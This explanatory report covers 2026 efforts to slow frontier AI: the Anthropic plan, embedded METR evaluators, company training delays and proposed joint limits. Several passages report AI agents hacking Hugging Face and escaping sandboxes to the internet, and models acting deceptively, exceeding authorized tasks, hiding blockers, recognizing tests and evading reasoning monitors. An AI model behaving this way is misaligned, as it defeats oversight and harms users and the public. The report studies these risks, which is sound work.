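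In his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed the July statement, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, whereas the July statement had not mentioned extinction or given any probability. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

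Another researcher, Joe Benton, had left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, and later warned that people might not survive the race. Resigning shows more conviction than signing a letter, because the employee gives up a job. But it also removes a worried person from the company, and a competitor may hire someone less worried to do the same work. Critics saw Coxon's exit as part of a campaign for regulation that would favor the largest companies. Coxon said he had decided alone and then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. Some of them did help spread his message.

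Within days, Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they agreed. Hindustan Times attributes this response to Coxon, and TheWrap says he probably prompted Amodei to write. The timing makes some influence plausible. But Amodei gave other reasons, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Pachocki had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention two days before Coxon resigned, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

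The July statement's own effect is harder to isolate. Amodei and Altman both used its phrase, "pace the frontier", and Pachocki, who had signed a request for tools, later called for their use. The statement probably made such calls easier, since each leader knew that senior people at rival companies had already taken a similar position in public. However, Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports that Coxon credited incidents such as the Hugging Face attack with making a deal between American labs more feasible. He did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race.

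### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once stopped some of their own research after a letter from colleagues. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked all scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from viruses that infect animals, including some that cause tumors. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

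Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but the most dangerous would remain off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them within three years, as experience made the early fears seem exaggerated.

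Funding accounts for part of the difference from AI. Most of the biologists worked at universities on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. The biotechnology industry had barely begun, and Genentech, its first major company, was two months old when the guidelines appeared. Frontier AI companies depend on private investment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion in September 2026, according to TheWrap, and Google's parent company planned to invest $195 billion to $205 billion that year. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

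The biologists could also name the experiments they were postponing and continue other work until a meeting seven months away. Automated AI research has no such clear boundary, because the model that fixes an ordinary bug can also help train its successor. The July escape also showed that AI companies have no equivalent of a sealed laboratory that they can trust to contain much more capable models.

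Biologists also had less reason to cheat than AI companies do. A university scientist who broke the moratorium would gain little without publishing the results, and publication would expose the violation. An AI company can profit from a training run it keeps secret. The need to publish also did not restrain governments. At about the time of Berg's letter, the Soviet Union was starting a secret program to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, and the moratorium included no inspections that could have found it.

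Berg and his colleagues applied the moratorium to themselves before any government required it, whereas the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools and kept working. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing those tools without waiting for the US government. The labs could begin as the biologists did, by naming specific experiments that none of them should run yet, such as letting a model train its successor without human review.

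## Anthropic's three-step plan and evaluators inside the companies

The employees had asked for a way to slow down later, but on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei argued that frontier companies should start slowing down now. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. In October it gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, much the same access as its own staff. Evaluators could let others check whether a company has slowed down, though their presence alone does not slow it down.

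### Why a slowdown in 2026 and not in 2023

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when the Future of Life Institute called for one in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were hardly capable of deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies.

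The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

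According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to use that time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, learn more about what happens inside their models (interpretability) and test them for longer. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use the technology.

The wish for public debate weakens his case against a pause in 2023. Even if the models were too weak to study, governments and companies could have used the time to build institutions, including standards and funding for embedded evaluators, which didn't require more capable models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after the essay, acknowledged that there were still no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to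 fund them.

### How the three steps fit together

Under the first step, each frontier company hosts a team of embedded evaluators. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment during and after training. Anthropic adopted this step alone and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

The second step is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some forms of such an agreement could break antitrust law, so Amodei says they need government support. The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible, with close attention to whether anyone can verify that they comply. The steps do not have to happen in this order.

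Still, the second step depends heavily on the first. Companies cannot tell from their rivals' product launches whether those rivals have slowed their research, but evaluators who see training runs could tell them, if the terms of access allow it.

Frontier companies had already begun discussing the second step. TheWrap cites a report in The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had quietly discussed a standards body to coordinate model testing. Altman reportedly believed that the companies would have to create it without the US government's support.

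### The race to the top

The plan continues a strategy that Amodei calls the "race to the top". A company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and competition for staff and customers then pushes its rivals to adopt them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

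In the two-company race, this would raise the payoff for a company that is careful while its rival is not. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and even the best current safety practices fall far short.

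The plan's first step was a good test of the strategy because Anthropic made a specific promise that its competitors could match, and one of them did so within hours.

### Who endorsed what

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. This was the clearest commitment from a rival chief executive, though it covered only the first step of Anthropic's plan. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details "need working through", and did not commit Google DeepMind to anything specific.

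Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk first responded "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk was therefore supporting only slower releases, whereas Amodei had asked for the models themselves to improve more slowly.

Mark Zuckerberg was not among the executives who backed the essay that day, and Meta did not respond when TheWrap asked about the proposal. The White House Accord he signed later that month is the best guide to what he would accept, and it includes outside auditors but no limit on the speed of AI development.

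President Trump dismissed the warnings while visiting Ireland that weekend. He said "we can put guardrails" on AI but added that "whoever wins with AI wins". According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump signed the Accord about two weeks later, so he evidently objected more to slowing down than to outsiders inspecting the companies.

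### Share sales, market leaders and China

Anthropic published the essay while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, said that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for its credibility on safety and that an essay like this one strengthened that credibility. TheWrap adds that a call for slower progress could lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic should move. On the day the essay came out, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale because of safety concerns.

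Amodei answered a similar charge from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, after a dispute over a bill that Anthropic had drafted. His reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists choices that cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and he thinks the delay used up much of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to drive away biologists, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

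Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on automated AI research, and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei called the first two ordinary business that predated his essay and defended the third as necessary flexibility. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, but none involved slowing the development of a model. Anthropic did not announce such a slowdown until the end of November. The share sale is a reason to doubt Amodei's motives, but it doesn't affect whether his argument about time is correct.

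Critics also suspect that the plan would entrench today's leaders. Amodei gives them some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The effect depends on the kind of limit. Holding every company to the same rate of improvement would keep the leaders ahead, but barring each company from passing a certain level of capability until it meets safety conditions could let the others catch up while the leaders wait.

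Evaluators are expensive, so they could add to the leading companies' advantage. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which few smaller developers could match. However, Amodei wants governments to require evaluators only at frontier companies, which can afford them. The risk to smaller developers would grow if lawmakers later extended the requirement to all developers.

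The objection about China is harder to answer. TheWrap says there is no chance that China would slow down voluntarily and that the two countries are about even. Romero thinks China is so far behind that the US could slow down and still keep its lead. UK AISI's findings fall between these views. In July it estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If that gap is typical and Chinese developers keep up their speed, a delay of one or two years would give them more than enough time to catch up.

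Amodei's answer is to slow China's progress as well. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a competitor's outputs. These measures may preserve the lead, but they make his third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance.

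### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic already published model cards and risk reports that were hundreds of pages long. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for adding evaluators: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator working inside the company can notice what it left out of a report, in addition to the mistakes that someone who only receives the report could find.

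Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

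The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. The evaluators' METR colleagues do not have access to their work.

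The worry about leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of several frontier companies would be an attractive target. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The terms for publication were harder to agree on. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed content.

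Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards, and Anthropic has held early talks with Hugging Face.

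There is much less public evidence of what OpenAI has done. When Altman made his promise in September, he said there would be more to share soon, but a month later OpenAI was still negotiating over publication. Mowshowitz credits the labs with letting evaluators in but argues that none has given them fully employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

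### Money, removal and the comparison with banks

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a company's goodwill to stay funded. Accenture, by contrast, earns money by helping clients use AI, which gives it a commercial reason to avoid alarming conclusions. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

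Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing it to banking, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does at the biggest national banks in the United States.

| | METR at Anthropic | Government examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | The regulator |
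| Who pays | METR's donors | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| What they can see | Most internal information, with three excluded categories | All of the bank's affairs, by law |
| What they can publish | Their findings, apart from required redactions | Almost nothing, though the regulator publishes most formal orders |
| Who can end their access | Presumably Anthropic, since no law requires it to host them | Only the regulator |
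| What they can enforce | Nothing | Through the regulator, fines, changes in practice and limits on growth |

METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but it cannot make Anthropic do anything. Bank regulators can even slow a bank's growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank fixed its internal controls, and kept the limit in place until 2025. A frontier company under a similar order could keep running its current models but could not train a larger one until its safeguards passed inspection.

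Outside reviewers can find problems that then don't get fixed in time. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. If Anthropic didn't act on a problem METR found, METR could only publicize it, and Anthropic could respond by choosing a different evaluator next time. That could tempt evaluators to soften their findings, although METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows no sign of this so far.

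The size of the team is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Large banks have bigger, rotating teams of examiners, while METR's six have to both read a whole company's internal documents and design their own tests. Krell still thought the arrangement was better than none, and that the number of evaluators should rise as models become more capable.

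### What METR could establish from Anthropic's risk report

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had evaluators inside the company. In a review published in May (METR, 2026), it examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found that Anthropic's report relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

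The October 20 review concerned a broader claim, made in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the report, the models are probably not very good at acting covertly, the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and severe misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behavior. If a model did try to cause harm, the report argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

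Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

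The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to confidential material, since they could report, without publishing the examples, that the public version was too favorable.

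The review also had limits. METR had agreed to do it before the October terms existed, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report, so they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had not written down. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and the changes prompted by the review were minor.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more for pacing than the agreement itself. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that gives little reason to think its successor will be safe. How long the conclusion holds depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether safeguards improve.

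### What deeper access added in November

METR measured that speed using interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data, including test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded evaluator program and was not part of it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

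METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the change is much harder to see in public models alone. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its pace and still move as fast as it did in 2025.

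Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, since a report meant to support pacing should not help developers accelerate. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served.

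The deeper access also led to a disagreement over Anthropic's own rules. The company had set an early warning threshold for automated AI research, and its August report included a revised version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could publish its view, but it could not take the dispute to a regulator, as a bank examiner could. Anthropic still decided what the threshold meant and what to do about it.

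## Delays that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training runs and releases, although no law or agreement required it. Most delays followed a security failure or a bad test result, but Anthropic said no incident had prompted the training delay it announced on November 30. By early December no competitor had announced a matching delay, and the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

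| Delay in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Other training | Anthropic |
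| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not disclosed | Launches of other models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | For good, though a successor came out in November | Work on the successor | Anyone could see that the model did not appear |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research | METR's evaluators, in principle |
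| Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Until its misuse filters improve | Sales of existing models | Anyone can see whether a new model appears |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Safety research, and capabilities research with older models | METR's evaluators, in principle |

### OpenAI's pause after the July attack

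After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, which was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest risk threshold for hacking.

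The pause addressed a likely cause of the attack. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies traced their agents' behavior partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model rewarded for results may learn to get them by cheating.

When OpenAI described the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Those jobs could resume only after OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* says the largest run stopped for a few weeks. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

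The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. Automated monitors now examine models' activity during training and tests that involve tools. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models, and this overhead continues after training resumes.

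After two incidents that it reported in late July, Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a UK AISI test. The model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool to block escape attempts.

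Both companies asked METR to review the incidents, but the public has only the companies' word for how long training stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent in a search exercise exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users'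 images.

OpenAI later said that this pause covered both training and evaluation and came "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify. It also said it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Webtekno found it unclear at the end of November whether the pause was still in force. Customers would have noticed little, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22.

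OpenAI was also short of compute that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve them. But the shortage does not mean that OpenAI paused training to save compute.

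OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the clearest case of a test result stopping a launch. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, found that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so no government tester or outside auditor had to intervene.

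GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a model better than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

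The results are hard to interpret because models can behave better when they recognize a test. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI had faced this problem before. 80,000 Hours says that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The three decisions suggest that OpenAI will withhold a model that visibly fails its tests but release one whose tests are inconclusive. As models get better at recognizing tests, that rule will catch fewer dangerous ones.

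### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Anthropic's three measures apply to different stages of a model's life cycle. The first delays pretraining of the company's next model from November to January. Amodei will extend the delay if he is unsatisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by then. He said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

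Anthropic is using the six-week delay mainly for security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company probably found many of these before the delay began, so the figure is better evidence of how much work there was than of what the delay achieved.

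The second measure pauses the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. It took effect soon after the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Customers can keep using the existing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding up internal and customer launches has led to "costly delays".

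Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only one of the three measures that directly limits recursive self-improvement, because it briefly keeps each new model from helping to build the next. But Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

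The METR evaluators embedded at Anthropic could help outsiders check the first and third measures. They should be able to tell whether a large run has started early or whether researchers are using a new model too soon, and they can publish most of what they find. OpenAI had no comparable arrangement during its September pause.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

A training run is only one part of making a more capable model, so delaying the run may not delay the model. Suppose a company needs a three-month training run and six months of separate research to build a dangerous system, and plans to start both at the same time. If the run starts six weeks late, it still finishes before the research does, and the company has the dangerous system on the same date. If the research takes only three months, the late run delays the system by the full six weeks.

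Real companies fall somewhere in between. While they wait, researchers can improve the methods for the delayed run, so the resulting model may be better than the one they would have trained earlier. They can also use the chips set aside for the run for other experiments. The company loses the new model's help with research for six weeks, but its existing models can do much of that work.

Lifland (2026) published the AI Futures Project's estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The group uses a computer model of AI progress. In the version it released in December 2025, progress depends on training compute and software efficiency. People and AI systems improve software efficiency through experiments, and better AI speeds up those experiments, which then produce better AI.

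The estimate compares two versions of the future.

1. In the first, Anthropic does not delay anything. The model projects when dangerous capabilities would arrive, using a range of assumptions because many of the inputs are uncertain.
2. In the second, pretraining starts six weeks late but the rest of the company's research continues.
3. The difference between the two arrival dates is the delay in dangerous capabilities. The median is two to three days, which means that half of the projected delays are shorter and half are longer.

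Delaying the run by 42 days therefore delays dangerous capabilities by only 5 to 7 percent of that time, or about two to three days. Lifland thinks the true percentage is slightly higher.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that other research continues unaffected. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. If they would otherwise have improved its models, their absence slows that research. Research could also speed up if Anthropic gives researchers the chips it had reserved for the run.

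The result also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines after METR's November report on Anthropic. He agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, lower than the group's forecast. If progress depends more on large training runs than the group assumes, delaying one would set progress back further.

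If a rival builds the first dangerous system, Anthropic's delay may not postpone that system at all. But the estimate measures only time. Six weeks of security work before a training run could prevent the theft of a dangerous model, even if it delayed that model by only three days.

Amodei argues that the delay is substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). His argument is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company that launches a product six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous.

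### What the 14-day wait would add

The waiting period could matter more than the training delay because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. Lifland estimated the dates of two earlier milestones. The table shows how long each would be delayed.

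| Length of wait | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay grows with each milestone because the company has to wait again for every new model. It is not larger because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

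Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would total 84 days.

Lifland's estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. In these projections, both the 14-day wait and the longer one he wants Congress to require fall far short of that.

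### The case for acting alone

Amodei is counting on the time gained, but he also hopes rivals will follow Anthropic's example, in line with his "race to the top" strategy. Lifland considers the measures far too weak but still sees value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones. Anthropic will learn, for example, how to decide which models the rule covers and how to keep researchers from using them.

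A delay can also be stronger evidence than a statement that a company is willing to slow down. Any executive can sign a letter in favor of pacing and keep racing, but a company that postpones a training run sets back its own work. In a trust dilemma, seeing this may persuade a rival to slow down too. This works only if the rival can verify the delay and does not attribute it to a chip shortage or a technical problem.

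Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but it gives other chief executives less reason to fear that shareholders would punish them for a delay.

People disagree about how much a careful company should give up on its own. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes pressing companies to stop alone. Alexander worries that if no global agreement follows, the world will need safety-minded companies at the frontier, and those would be the ones that had stopped. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander's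 objection has less force against a six-week delay, which leaves Anthropic in the race, though a delay short enough to keep a company competitive also gains little time.

When a company delays a release, rivals can take advantage of the delay and undo its benefit. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause protects OpenAI from losing customers to a reckless rival, but it also means one company's carelessness could lower standards at another.

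### What competitors did

OpenAI was the first to respond to Amodei's essay. Within a few hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They cited the September pause as evidence of the company's commitment but did not announce a new delay. According to Siddiqui, Altman had told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. No joint pause had followed by early December.

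Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow.

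Rivals had had less than a week to respond to Anthropic's announcement, and a company can delay a training run without saying so. Still, OpenAI had taken only hours in September to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, though that promise did not require OpenAI to postpone a model.

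## Proposals for joint limits and ways to check them

A joint limit is a rule that several companies follow so that none falls behind by being careful. Companies and researchers have proposed four main kinds: capability checkpoints, caps on training compute, limits on automated AI research, and common waiting periods. No group of frontier companies had adopted any of them by early December 2026. Outside auditors could already use company records to check some limits, but most tools for catching a company determined to cheat are still being researched.

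| Limit | What triggers it | What a company must do | Who would decide | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoint | A model reaches an agreed score or shows a dangerous ability | Stop until agreed safeguards are in place | The companies jointly, or a public authority | Test less, or make the model look weaker than it is |
| Cap on training compute | A training run approaches a set number of operations | Stop the run or get approval | A government or treaty body | Split the run, or improve the model in ways the cap does not count |
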